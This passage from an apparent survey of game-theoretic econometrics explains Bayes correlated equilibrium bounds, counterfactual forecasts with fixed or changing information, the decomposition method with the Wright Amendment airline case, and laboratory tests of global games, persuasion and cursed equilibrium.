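The ranges for the expected number of players are also inconclusive. Without the mall, the lower limit falls in all eight markets but the upper limit rises in most of them. If we assume that the players' information stays the same when the mall is removed, both limits fall in most of the markets. This is some evidence that malls could help supermarkets, but the number of players could still rise in any one market, because the ranges with and without the mall may overlap.

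Better estimates of the payoffs would only partly narrow the predictions. When Magnolfi and Roncoroni fix the payoffs at the values that fit best, the ranges for the probabilities of no entrants and of at least two entrants shrink by about 30% on average. The remaining width comes from not knowing the players' information or which equilibrium they would play.

### Estimating part of the information

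An analyst who finds the BCE set too wide can assume more about the players' information without fully adopting a benchmark information structure. In *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, Grieco divides each firm's unobserved profit into a part that all firms see and a part that only the firm itself sees, and uses the data to estimate how large each part is. The model reduces to complete information if all of the unobserved profit is public, and to own-payoff information if all of it is private.

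Unlike the BCE approach, Grieco's model estimates how much the firms know about each other. Magnolfi and Roncoroni report that his grocery data reject the case in which all information is private. But the model requires all firms to see the same public information and to learn nothing else about their rivals, so it cannot describe a supermarket chain that learns its rivals' costs through a political connection. Magnolfi and Roncoroni's approach allows for this.

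Koh does not specify what firms know, but assumes that they have seen their rivals' decisions and still do not want to change their own. A firm can learn from such decisions. For example, the founder of the coffee chain Tully's said that the chain opened shops across the street from Starbucks because Starbucks was good at finding locations. A firm in a stable market has had time to learn this way, so fewer possible payoffs are consistent with its behaviour.

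Koh applies the method to McDonald's and Burger King in the United States. Under some popular assumptions about information, no payoffs fit the data, while with no assumption so many fit that the result is uninformative. Koh gets a useful answer by assuming that McDonald's knows its own unobserved profits accurately while Burger King may know nothing about either company's. Under the same information assumptions, the stable-outcome set has at most 5% of the volume of the BCE set.

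That figure may exaggerate how much the individual intervals shrink, because Koh measures volume by multiplying the lengths of the intervals for all the parameters. With ten parameters, for example, shortening each interval by 26% would be enough to reduce the volume to 5% of its original size.

The assumption of stability can also be wrong. An analyst who treated the own-payoff outcomes of the entry game as stable would estimate a rivalry effect of −0.2 from the share of duopolies, just like the analyst who assumed complete information.

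### Single decisions, auctions and repeated competition

Even with only one decision-maker, the analyst may not know what that person knew about the state. Han and colleagues note that Gualdani and Sinha use BCE to study such choices. The choices alone may reveal little about payoffs. In the investment example, a firm loses 1 in the bad state and earns an unknown amount x in the good one. If the states are equally likely and the firm invests 60% of the time, obedience implies only that x is at least 0.2. If the analyst does not know the prior either, any positive x is possible, since a fully informed firm would invest 60% of the time if 60% of states were good.

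The analyst learns more if records show how the investments would have turned out. Suppose the firm invested in 90% of good states and 30% of bad ones. It was willing to invest when it did, so 0.9x must be at least 0.3. It was also willing to stay out when it did, so 0.1x must be at most 0.7. Therefore x is between 0.33 and 7, whatever the firm knew.

Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani, in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, use BCE to infer bidders' values from their bids, whether or not the good is worth the same to everyone. The earlier result on first-price auctions shows how much such estimates can depend on what the bidders are assumed to know. Suppose two bidders compete for drilling rights whose common value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some unknown maximum V, and the winning bid averages 10 million. Depending on the bidders' information, average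 revenue can be anything from V/6 to V/2, so the average value of the rights, V/2, is between 10 and 30 million. An analyst would estimate the average value at 10 million if they assumed that both bidders knew what the rights were worth, and at 15 million if they assumed that one bidder knew and the other knew nothing.

When firms compete over many periods, obedience means that a firm told to enter must prefer entering after counting the effect on its later profits as well as today's. Economists have extended BCE to such games by assuming that firms' strategies depend only on current conditions, such as who is already in the market. Magnolfi and Roncoroni kept to a single period partly because most models with many periods need strong assumptions about information. The extension reduces that need, but the analyst has to solve a larger problem, and a mistaken belief about rivals can affect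 the value a firm places on every future period.

### Recovering the information itself

Some analysts want to find out what the players knew, as well as estimate payoffs without assuming it. Han and colleagues suggest that their test of minimum information could help detect corruption. In public procurement, for example, a company that donates to politicians might receive inside information about its competitors' bids.

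In some games, the analyst can infer part of the players' information directly from their behaviour. *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (Miyashita, 2026) studies games with a very large number of players, normally distributed states and signals, and linear best responses, as in the example of firms choosing output. The analyst sees the state and the players' actions after the fact. Many information structures could have produced the same behaviour, but one of them always gives each player a single signal made up of the state and some noise. The data determine how strongly each signal depends on the state and how the noise is correlated across players.

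The simple structure sets a minimum for what each player knew. A firm's output depends on its signal, so the signal must be at least as informative about demand as the output is. If output has a correlation of 0.6 with the level of demand, the firm's signal must have explained at least 0.6², or 36%, of the variance of demand. This figure is exact if firms do not respond to each other, but if they do, a firm may have known more about demand than its output shows, because its output also reflects what it expects others to do.

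Miyashita uses this minimum to set a lower limit on how much total output will vary after a change such as a new tax rate. This limit also guarantees minimum levels of profits and expected tax revenue. The method does not carry over directly to the entry game, where a firm's decision to enter or stay out reveals much less than a choice of output.

### Estimating with a model that may be wrong

Even an analyst who allows for any information may have the wrong payoffs, prior or equilibrium assumption. A false model may nearly fit the data at a small set of parameter values, rather than fitting at none, and an analyst can easily mistake that small set for precise knowledge. For this situation, Kaido and Molinari's *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* proposes a method that looks for the parameter values that bring the model's predictions as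 close as possible to the data, measured by the likelihood of the data. At least one such value always exists, and the method gives valid confidence sets for these values whether or not the model is true.

Kaido and Molinari's method correctly measures uncertainty about the best-fitting payoffs, but it does not recover the true payoffs. Suppose the analyst of the entry game assumes complete information, sets the constant to zero and uses all the frequencies. The model then can't match the 36% of markets that are empty. It fits the data best with a rivalry effect of about −0.13, which implies that 25% of markets are empty and 19% have two firms. With enough data, the method's confidence set would narrow around −0.13, although the true effect is −0.5.

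## Forecasting the effect of a change in the rules

Past behaviour can also help an analyst who already knows the payoffs. What players did under the old rules is evidence of what they knew, which affects what they will do under new ones. Economists use the term "counterfactual" for a forecast under rules that nobody has yet observed.

The analyst first has to decide whether the change will affect what the players know. A wage subsidy makes jobs more valuable, but workers probably know as much as before about which jobs suit them. A law that makes firms publish their costs changes what they know about each other. Many changes are harder to classify. A large subsidy may lead workers to look into jobs they used to ignore, and a controversial reform gives every firm the same newspaper reports to read.

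### Playing the old and new games at once

For the case where players' information stays the same, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, imagine that the players play the old and new games at the same time, with the same signals. Each player i chooses an action aᵢ for the old game and âᵢ for the new one, and receives the sum of the two payoffs, uᵢ(a, θ) + ûᵢ(â, θ). This hypothetical linked game is useful because only the players' information connects its two halves.

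An outcome of the linked game is a joint distribution μ(a, â, θ). Summing it over â gives the old-game part, and summing it over a gives the new-game part. By their theorem, an outcome of the new game is consistent with the data and with fixed information if and only if it is the new-game part of a BCE of the linked game whose old-game part matches the data. An analyst who sees only actions, or only the winning bid in an auction, can still do the calculation by searching over every prior that fits the data.

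To prove one direction, suppose that some information structure produced the data, and take any equilibrium of the new game under the same information structure. Let every player use their strategies for both games at once. Because the payoffs add up, a player could gain by deviating only if a change in one of the games was profitable by itself, and none is. The combined strategies are therefore an equilibrium of the linked game, so their outcome is a BCE. Conversely, every BCE of the linked game comes from an equilibrium under some information structure. Each player's strategy in that equilibrium contains a strategy for each game, and these form an equilibrium of each game separately, since a player who could gain in one game could change their action there without changing the other.

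In the linked game, a player knows both recommendations when deciding whether to obey either. For every pair (aᵢ, âᵢ) and all alternatives aᵢ′ and âᵢ′, the conditions are

Σ μ(a, â, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0 and

Σ μ(a, â, θ) [ûᵢ(âᵢ, â₋ᵢ, θ) − ûᵢ(âᵢ′, â₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sums run over the states and the other players' pairs of actions. These conditions are linear, so the analyst can find the range of forecasts with the same kind of linear program as before.

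### A worker deciding whether to take a job

Bergemann and colleagues' first example is a simple version of Roy's 1951 model of how people choose occupations. A good job is worth 1 more than staying out of work, and a bad job is worth 1 less. Half of all jobs are good. Workers may not know which kind they have been offered, but the analyst later learns whether each job was good, including the jobs that were refused. Of every eight workers, three took a good job, one took a bad job, one refused a good job and three refused a bad one. The average payoff was therefore (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25.

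Suppose a subsidy now adds 0.4 to the value of any job. Let a = 1 mean that a worker took the job before, and â = 1 that the worker takes it with the subsidy. The highest average payoff is the solution to this linear program:

maximise 1.4 [μ(0, 1, G) + μ(1, 1, G)] − 0.6 [μ(0, 1, B) + μ(1, 1, B)]

subject to μ ≥ 0 and

- the data: μ(1, 0, G) + μ(1, 1, G) = 3/8, μ(1, 0, B) + μ(1, 1, B) = 1/8, μ(0, 0, G) + μ(0, 1, G) = 1/8 and μ(0, 0, B) + μ(0, 1, B) = 3/8;
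- obedience without the subsidy, for each â: μ(1, â, G) ≥ μ(1, â, B) and μ(0, â, G) ≤ μ(0, â, B);
- obedience with the subsidy, for each a: 1.4 μ(a, 1, G) ≥ 0.6 μ(a, 1, B) and 1.4 μ(a, 0, G) ≤ 0.6 μ(a, 0, B).

We can solve this program by hand. A worker who would take a job without the subsidy will also take it with one. These workers contribute 3/8 × 1.4 − 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.45 to the average payoff. Among those who refused, let g be the share of all workers who now accept a good job and b the share who now accept a bad one. They add 1.4g − 0.6b, which cannot be negative because they accept willingly. They were also right to refuse before, given what they knew, so g cannot exceed b. They therefore add at most 0.8g, and since g is at most 1/8, this is at most 0.1. The average payoff with the subsidy is between 0.45 and 0.55.

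Two assumptions about what workers know fit the past behaviour perfectly but predict different payoffs. If every worker has a signal that is right three times in four, the payoff is 0.45. A worker with a bad signal would still lose 0.1 on average by accepting, so the subsidy changes nobody's decision. If half the workers know exactly what the job is like and the other half know nothing, the payoff is 0.55. The uninformed workers used to be indifferent, and half of them accepted, but with the subsidy they all accept.

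Employment is harder to forecast than payoffs. It was 50% before the subsidy and can be anywhere from 50% to 92% with it. Even without a subsidy, employment could be anywhere from 25% to 75% the next time, because the analyst cannot rule out that many workers are indifferent. Their average payoff would still be exactly 0.25.

### What past choices reveal

The table shows workers' forecast average payoff with the subsidy, according to how well they chose in the past. In every row, half of the workers accepted the job. In the middle column, where the analyst observes every job, the share of refused jobs that were bad equals the share of accepted jobs that were good.

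| Accepted jobs that were good | Analyst observes all jobs | Analyst observes only accepted jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

If the analyst observes all jobs, the forecasts in the top and bottom rows are exact, because workers who chose no better than chance must have known nothing and workers who never made a mistake must have known everything. In the middle row, the choices leave some doubt about what the workers knew.

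The last column is more realistic, since wage records rarely show what the unemployed would have earned. Without those wages, the analyst knows only that at most half of the refused jobs were good, since otherwise workers would have accepted more of them. With a subsidy of 0.8, the missing wages widen the forecast in the middle row from 0.80–0.85 to 0.65–1.05. With a tax of 0.4, the forecast is 0.05–0.15 in both columns. Anyone who refused a job without the tax would also refuse it with the tax, so the analyst does not need to know what the refused jobs would have paid.

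An analyst can learn more if the cost of accepting a job varies at random. Suppose accepting is worth θ + 1 − 2ω, where θ is 1 for a good job and −1 for a bad one, and both the worker and the analyst observe ω. A worker who thinks the job is good with probability p expects to gain 2(p − ω), so refuses if p is below ω. If 30% of workers refuse when ω is 0.4 and 80% refuse when it is 0.6, then half have a p between 0.4 and 0.6. With enough such variation, the analyst can work out the whole distribution of workers' beliefs without observing any wages. When there is only one decision-maker, nothing else about the information affects the forecast.

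### Two firms and an entry subsidy

In the second example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. Each has an entry cost of 0 or 2, and all four combinations of costs are equally likely. Before entry costs, a lone entrant earns 3 and two entrants earn 1 each. The analyst sees that each firm entered exactly when its cost was 0.

Since the firms' decisions always matched their costs, each firm must have known its own cost. A low-cost firm makes a profit whatever its rival does, so we can't tell from its entry what it knew about the rival. But a high-cost firm gains 1 if it enters alone and loses 1 if its rival enters too. The rival enters half the time, so a high-cost firm that knows nothing about its rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. If high-cost firms had known anything about their rivals' costs, they would sometimes have thought a rival less likely than usual to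 enter, and would have entered themselves. They never did, so they knew nothing about their rivals' costs.

This is enough for an exact forecast of the effect of an entry tax of 0.5. The firms behave as before, and their total profit falls from 2 to 1.5. With an entry subsidy of 0.5, however, total profit can be anywhere from 1.83 to 2.33, including the subsidy. High-cost firms may now enter, and they may coordinate through a shared signal that has nothing to do with costs. At the top of the range, when both firms have high costs, exactly one enters two thirds of the time and neither enters otherwise. At the bottom, exactly one enters two thirds of the time and both enter otherwise. (Bergemann and colleagues print the limits on these coordinating signals as maximums when they should be minimums. The figures here use the corrected limits.)

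Even if the rules stay the same, total profit could be as low as 1.5 the next time, because high-cost firms, which are indifferent between entering and staying out, could start to enter. The payoff forecast for unchanged rules was exact with a single worker, but it may not be with several players, because one player's choice between equally good actions can hurt another.

### When the players' information may change

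If the new rules could change the players' information in any way, only the prior links the two games. The analyst then requires players to obey each recommendation when it is the only one they know. With a subsidy of 0.4, the workers' average payoff can be anything from 0.40, with no information, to 0.70, with complete information. This range is the same however well they chose in the past, because their old choices are no longer evidence of what they will know.

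The range for the two firms also becomes much wider. With the entry subsidy of 0.5, total profit would be only 1 if neither firm knew even its own cost, because each would expect a cost of 1 and both would always enter. If both firms knew both costs, and one of them entered when both costs were high, total profit would be about 2.88. The supermarket study's main forecasts also let information change without restriction, and Bergemann and colleagues report that holding it fixed narrowed those forecasts substantially.

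The analyst can often defend an intermediate assumption, such as that players will still know what they knew before but may learn more. Players then consider only the old recommendation when deciding whether to obey in the old game, but consider both recommendations in the new game. This gives a range of 0.45 to 0.70 for the worker. The analyst can also assume that players know less than before, for example to study a ban on using customer data in pricing.

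### Borrowing behaviour from places that already have the rule

Sometimes the new rule already exists in some of the markets in the data. Suppose some towns charge each firm that enters a tax of 0.25, everyone knows this, and the towns are otherwise alike. In the entry game with own-payoff information, two firms enter 9% of taxed towns and 16% of untaxed ones. An analyst can therefore predict that if the taxed towns abolished the tax, two firms would enter 16% of them. Under complete information the shares would be 1.6% and 6.25%, and the analyst would correctly predict 6.25%. In both cases the analyst can make the prediction without knowing the payoffs or the information structure.

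Labour economists have long made forecasts of this kind by a method they call decomposition. If m(x) is the average behaviour in markets with observed characteristics x, and the policy changes x to f(x), the forecast is the average of m(f(x)) over the markets. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2020) works out when this method is valid in games.

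The policy must change only something that all players observe, and the change must not affect what they believe about one another's private circumstances. The unobserved influences on payoffs must also be unrelated to the policy, at least among markets that are alike in other observed respects. For example, if only unattractive towns had abolished the tax, comparing them with towns that kept it would be misleading.

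When there are several equilibria, Canen and Song also need an invariance condition. Let e(· | w) be the probabilities with which players end up in each equilibrium when the payoff state is w, and let e_f(· | w) be the same probabilities after the policy. The condition is that

e_f(· | w) = e(· | w)

for every w at which the possible equilibrium actions are the same before and after the policy. It holds automatically if there is only one equilibrium. It also holds if, for instance, players always choose the equilibrium that is best for a particular firm. It fails if the policy changes which firm the others expect to enter. In the entry game under complete information, either firm could be the lone entrant in one market in 16. If the firms used to share these markets equally and firm 1 now takes them all, the forecast of each firm's entry rate is wrong by about three percentage points, although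 the forecast of the number of entrants is still right.

A change in players' private circumstances causes a different error. Suppose a policy raises every firm's private payoff by 0.5 in the entry game with own-payoff information. Before the policy, firms entered if their payoff was at least 0.2, and applying this rule to the new payoffs predicts an entry rate of 65%. But each firm now expects more competition and enters only if its payoff is at least 0.3, so the actual rate is 60%.

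If the policy takes some markets outside the range of the data, the method gives bounds instead of a single number. The analyst calculates the lower bound by assuming that the firm enters none of those markets, and the upper bound by assuming that it enters all of them. If a tenth of markets fall outside the range, the bounds on the firm's entry rate are ten percentage points apart.

In a 2021 version of the paper, Canen and Song also allowed a policy to give players new signals, such as official reports on a reform. These signals contained no new information about the state or about what rivals had known, so they could only help players coordinate. The November 2026 version omits this case and assumes that the policy leaves the information structure unchanged. The invariance condition seems too strong for the omitted case, because it would require players with a new way to coordinate to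 choose among equilibria exactly as before. Neither version covers a law that makes firms reveal their costs. If the taxed towns published all firms' payoffs when they abolished the tax, two firms would enter in 6.25% of the towns, not 16%.

### A forecast that history tested

From 1979, the Wright Amendment allowed flights from Dallas Love Field only to Texas and some neighbouring states, to encourage airlines to use the newer Dallas Fort Worth airport. In 2009, Ciliberto and Tamer forecast how repealing the law would affect which routes airlines served. They assumed complete information and reported the largest possible increase for each airline. The repeal took effect in 2014, and Canen and Song compared what happened on 81 routes with this forecast and with their own, which used the same pre-repeal data. The linear version of their forecast assumes that each characteristic of a route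 has a constant effect on entry, while the flexible version averages over similar routes. The table gives the change in the share of routes served, in percentage points.

| Airline | Decomposition, linear | Decomposition, flexible | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Actual change by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | −3 | +13 | +46 | −4 |
| Delta | −2 | +17 | +50 | +46 |
| Southwest | +51 | +45 | +47 | +47 |
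| United | −1 | +4 | +15 | 0 |

The decomposition was very accurate for Southwest and United, and its linear version was also accurate for American. But the decomposition missed Delta's expansion almost entirely. Canen and Song suggest that Delta may have changed after it bought Northwest Airlines. They also point out that Delta flew from Love Field only to Atlanta, but each connection through Atlanta counts as a separate route in the data. A single decision by Delta may therefore explain most of the error. The deal that ended the restrictions also reduced the number of gates at Love Field, and the forecast did not account for this. Ciliberto and Tamer's maximums were consistent with the results, but a regulator could not have used them to predict that Delta would expand and American would not.

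### Choosing a method

Decomposition is the natural choice if the data include similar markets that already have the new rule, all players can see which rule applies, and the new rule does not change their information, the set of possible players or the available actions. The analyst can test the method by using some of these markets to forecast behaviour in the others. Large errors suggest that the markets differ in ways that the firms can see but the analyst cannot. If the forecast gets the number of entrants right but not which firms enter, the invariance condition has probably failed.

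If no market has the new rule yet, but the analyst knows the payoffs and expects players to know what they knew before, the linked game is the better choice. Behaviour outside the range it predicts is a sign that the players' information did change. For example, the subsidy of 0.4 cannot reduce employment below 50% if workers' information stays the same. If employment fell to 40%, workers must have learned something that discouraged them, or the analyst had the wrong payoffs. With data from two earlier sets of rules, the analyst can run a similar check in advance by linking those two games. If no BCE matches both sets of data, either the players' information changed between them or the model is wrong in some other way.

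If a policy changes what players learn, the unrestricted bounds are appropriate, or the version in which players may gain knowledge but not lose it. The unrestricted bounds are too cautious if they depend on players forgetting something they clearly know. In the entry game, total profit falls to 1 only if firms that have always matched their decisions to their own costs no longer know them.

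## Testing the predictions on people

When a forecast fails outside the laboratory, the analyst can seldom tell whether the players had different information from what the analyst assumed, or had the assumed information and reasoned badly. In an experiment, a computer draws the state and the experimenter decides what each subject sees, so the experimenter can change only the information and check whether behaviour changes as Bayes Nash equilibrium predicts.

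Even then, subjects may misread the instructions or suspect that others received different ones. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), which reports an experiment with 606 students at Purdue University, describes a usual precaution. The experimenters told all subjects that everyone had the same instructions and that nobody would be deceived. This makes the information common, but subjects may still doubt that the others understood it.

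### Public and private signals in a speculative attack

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared public with private signals in a game modelled on a currency attack. The figures below come from their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001). The subjects, 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, played in groups of 15.

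Each student chose between a safe payoff T, which was 20 or 50, and an attack. An attack paid Y, a random number between 10 and 90, if at least 15(80 − Y)/Z students attacked, and nothing otherwise. Z was 60 or 100, so at Y = 50 an attack needed eight students to succeed when Z was 60 and five when it was 100. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private signal within 10 of Y. Students made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds, and learned after each round what Y had been and how many had attacked.

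The table gives the signal above which students attacked, averaged over students without previous experience of the game.

| Safe payoff | Attackers needed at Y = 50 | Private signals: predicted | Private signals: observed | Public signals: predicted | Public signals: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 20 to 73.3 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 20 to 76 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 50 to 73.3 | 53.0 |
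| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 50 to 76 | 52.6 |

The private-signal prediction was good when the safe payoff was 20, but up to nine units too high when that payoff was 50. Thresholds rose with the safe payoff and with the number of attackers needed, as the theory predicts.

Public signals lowered the average threshold by 2 to 5 units, whereas raising the safe payoff from 20 to 50 moved it by about 15 or more. Public signals also made a successful attack about three percentage points more likely. Cheung also found in an experiment that public access to information helped attacks succeed.

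Thresholds varied about as much between groups with public signals as between groups with private ones. Some economists had feared that public signals would make attacks unpredictable, because in theory each group could then have a different threshold. Students with public signals behaved roughly as if they thought each of the others would attack with probability two thirds, although Heinemann and colleagues arrived at that number only after seeing the data.

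The cause of the nine-unit error is harder to establish. Students may have treated their private signals as if everyone had seen the same number, in which case a threshold of 57 could be an equilibrium. Or they may have understood the signals but not followed the long chain of reasoning that leads to 66. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the students believed.

### More precise signals

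In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino (2020) asked their subjects directly. They matched 202 students at New York University in pairs for 50 rounds. Each student chose between a risky action, which cost 18 and paid θ if it succeeded, and a safe action, which paid nothing. θ was normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 50, and each student saw it with an independent error. When θ was between 0 and 100, the risky action succeeded only if both students took it.

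| Standard deviation of the error | Equilibrium threshold | Observed | Observed when subjects also reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 100 | 22.1 | not run |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

In equilibrium, noisier signals make students more willing to take the risk, because they rely less on a discouraging signal and more on the favourable average of 50, and expect their partners to do the same. The subjects instead became less willing as signals got noisier. With precise signals, their thresholds were close to 18, the best threshold for the pair, and they earned more than they would have in equilibrium. Szkup and Trevino found similar thresholds when they changed partners every round, which suggests that this cooperation did not depend on playing with the same partner throughout.

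Subjects' reported beliefs suggest that wrong information is unlikely to explain their departures from the theory. When the error was 10, they gave their signal an average weight of 0.97 in estimating θ, close to the 0.96 that Bayes' rule gives. But their expectations about their partners differed from the equilibrium prediction. They were too optimistic that their partners would take the risk when signals were precise, and too pessimistic when signals were noisy.

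These expectations were close to what partners did, and the students' mistake was confined to a narrow band of signals. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 and the partner's threshold is 19.2, a student's best reply is a threshold of about 20.8. Only signals between these two thresholds lead her to the wrong action, and they occur about once in a hundred rounds. The equilibrium of 35.3 takes a long series of such small corrections to reach, and 50 rounds gave students little chance to learn even the first.

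### Senders who can commit

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested Bayesian persuasion in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. Their 2019 working paper reports six treatments with 384 students. A computer draws one ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earns $2 for correctly guessing the drawn ball's colour, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red.

The sender first chooses a rule for sending messages, which the receiver sees. The rule determines the message with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment. Otherwise the message is the one the sender chooses after seeing the ball. In half the treatments the sender may lie, and in the other half she may only tell the truth or stay silent.

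With full commitment, a sender who may lie should announce "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A sender who may not lie should stay silent in those same cases and reveal the remaining blue balls. Either way, the receiver then faces even odds, and guesses red two thirds of the time overall. The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make from the sender's messages.

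| Probability that the rule applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lying allowed: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Lying not allowed: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lying not allowed: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could not. Receivers also responded to commitment. When lying was allowed and the rule always applied, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often if the rule made red the more likely colour. When the rule applied only 20% of the time, the difference was 6 points.

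Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to senders who ignore their power to commit. Such a sender always says "red" if she can lie, and reveals every red ball if she can't. Since both players could see the rule, ignoring that power would be a failure of reasoning. Receivers made mistakes in Bayesian updating, but they responded similarly to equally strong evidence whether or not senders could lie, so these mistakes probably do not explain the gap.

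The evidence that senders who could lie revealed too little depends on the measure. A sender who says "red" for 55% of blue balls, slightly above the ideal 50%, gets a correlation of zero, because a Bayesian would then always guess blue. Another measure is the average probability a Bayesian would give to red when the ball is red, minus the average when it is blue. With full commitment and lying allowed, theory predicts a difference of 0.25, and the observed difference was 0.30. When lying was not allowed, the prediction was the same but the observed difference was 0.69, so those senders clearly revealed too much.

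### Separating wrong information from wrong reasoning

Removing the other players is one way to separate the two failures. *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) compares a game with an equivalent task for one person. Subjects bought too much information in both, but relied too heavily on their private information only in the game. They could evidently use a signal properly when alone, so the overuse must have come from having to think about other players.

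Another way is to add information that should make no difference. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), subjects try to guess a hidden state over several rounds. Depending on the treatment, they see only their own signals, or also the other subjects' actions, signals or both. By the last round, they should be right 81% of the time if they see only their own signals and 99% if they see everyone's. Seeing the others' actions as well as their signals should not help, since the actions only reflect those signals. If subjects who see both follow the actions, they are making a mistake that a lack of information can't explain.

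Fehr and Heinemann sent subjects in a coordination game random signals unrelated to payoffs. Private signals could change behaviour when highly correlated, even though responding to them was not an equilibrium. An analyst would probably have left such signals out of the information structure as irrelevant.

Experimenters can also replace the opponent with a computer whose strategy the subject knows. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Holt and Sherman. A buyer makes one offer for a company worth v to its owner and 1.5v to the buyer. The computer plays the owner, who alone knows v. To the buyer, v is equally likely to be anywhere from X to X + R. The owner accepts any offer above v, so acceptance is a sign that v is low.

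If v is between 10 and 50, the best offer is 20. A buyer who overlooks the bad news expects the company to be worth 45 and offers 27.5. If v is between 10 and 25, the best offer is still 20, but the same mistake leads to an offer of about 18. Holt and Sherman made buyers offer too much or too little by changing X and R, which a simple taste for winning would not explain.

### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin proposed a model of this mistake in 2005. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) illustrates it with a used-car buyer who ignores the link between what the seller knows about the car and the seller's willingness to sell it. In a cursed equilibrium, each player knows how likely the others' actions are and how likely each state is, given her own signal, but treats the two as independent. Instead of the expected payoff

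Σ P(a₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ), she maximises Σ P(a₋ᵢ | tᵢ) P(θ | tᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ).

Cohen and Li give an example in which the state is good with probability ¾. Player 1 sees the state and participates exactly when it is good. Player 2 does not see it and must decide whether to enter. Entering earns 1 if player 1 participates. If player 1 does not participate, entering loses 1 in the good state and 5 in the bad one.

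Since player 1 is absent only in the bad state, entering is worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5 = −½, and player 2 should stay out. A cursed player 2 knows that player 1 is absent a quarter of the time, but treats the absence as unrelated to the state. She expects to lose an average of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2 when she enters without player 1, so entering seems to be worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = ¼, and she always enters.

Players can also be partly cursed, putting weight χ on the mistaken calculation and 1 − χ on the correct one. In this example, player 2 enters if χ is above two thirds.

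The mistake is common in auctions for goods worth the same to every bidder. The most optimistic bidder tends to win, and bidders who forget this pay too much. Cohen and Li report that managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts professionally, did no better in the laboratory than students. Bidders who find it hard to form beliefs about others could make the same mistake. Koch and Penczynski (2014), in *The Winner's Curse*, rewrote a simple auction so that bidders no longer had to work out what winning would imply. Behaviour changed significantly, and it also changed when subjects faced simple computerised opponents, so both difficulties seem to contribute to the mistake.

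Cursed equilibrium awkwardly assumes that players have learned how often others take each action but have never noticed their own losses. Cohen and Li therefore drop the requirement that beliefs about others' play be correct, and keep only the mistaken inference. Their version suits people who are playing a game for the first time.

Cursedness does not explain every failure either. Szkup and Trevino reject it for their 2020 experiment, but they model a cursed student as one who thinks her partner may choose by tossing a coin. Even under Eyster and Rabin's definition, fully cursed students would have thresholds of about 35.9, 34.2 and 30.4 for errors of 1, 10 and 20. These thresholds fall as signals become noisier, but the observed ones were higher with noisy signals than with precise ones. A student with a very precise signal almost knows θ, so she has little to learn from her partner's action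 and cursedness hardly affects her.

### Why the bounds cover only wrong information

Subjects may suspect that others have different signals, or may know something the experimenter did not intend them to know. Their behaviour is still a Bayes correlated equilibrium if they share the assumed prior and play an equilibrium given what they know. But obedience requires them to draw the right conclusions from what they know. In Cohen and Li's example, when player 1 participates in the good state and only then, player 2 can enter at most 90% of the time under obedience, whereas a cursed player 2 enters every time.

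The same problem arises in auctions. *An experimental study of a continuous Japanese-English auction for the wallet game* (Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which each bidder sees the contents of her own wallet and the prize is worth the total of all the wallets. The price rises until only one bidder is left. The subjects seemed to bid the prize's expected value given their own wallet, as fully cursed bidders would.

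Suppose two wallets are each equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 100. A cursed bidder with 20 in her wallet expects 50 in the other and stays in until the price reaches 70. She wins only if her rival has a smaller amount, y, and leaves at 50 + y. She then pays 50 + y for a prize worth 20 + y, losing 30 every time she wins. No further information could make this strategy sensible, because she would do better by leaving at once.

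An analyst who sees only prices may miss the mistake. The average price with cursed bidders is 83. In the standard equilibrium, where each bidder stays until the price is twice the amount in her wallet, it would be 67. If neither bidder had looked in her wallet and both stayed until the price reached the average value of the prize, it would be 100. A price of 83 is therefore within the bounds for an analyst who does not know whether the bidders looked. The analyst could wrongly conclude that they were poorly informed, and expect the price to fall if they were shown what is in their wallets.

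The bounds cannot easily be adapted to cursed players. They assume that if an action is best after each of two signals, it is still best for a player who forgets which one she saw, and this can fail for a cursed player. If her signals reveal the state, she has nothing more to infer about it from other players' actions, so she chooses correctly. Once she forgets those signals, she can choose wrongly because she neglects the link between the other players' actions and what they know. An analyst therefore has to specify the players' signals to predict cursed behaviour.
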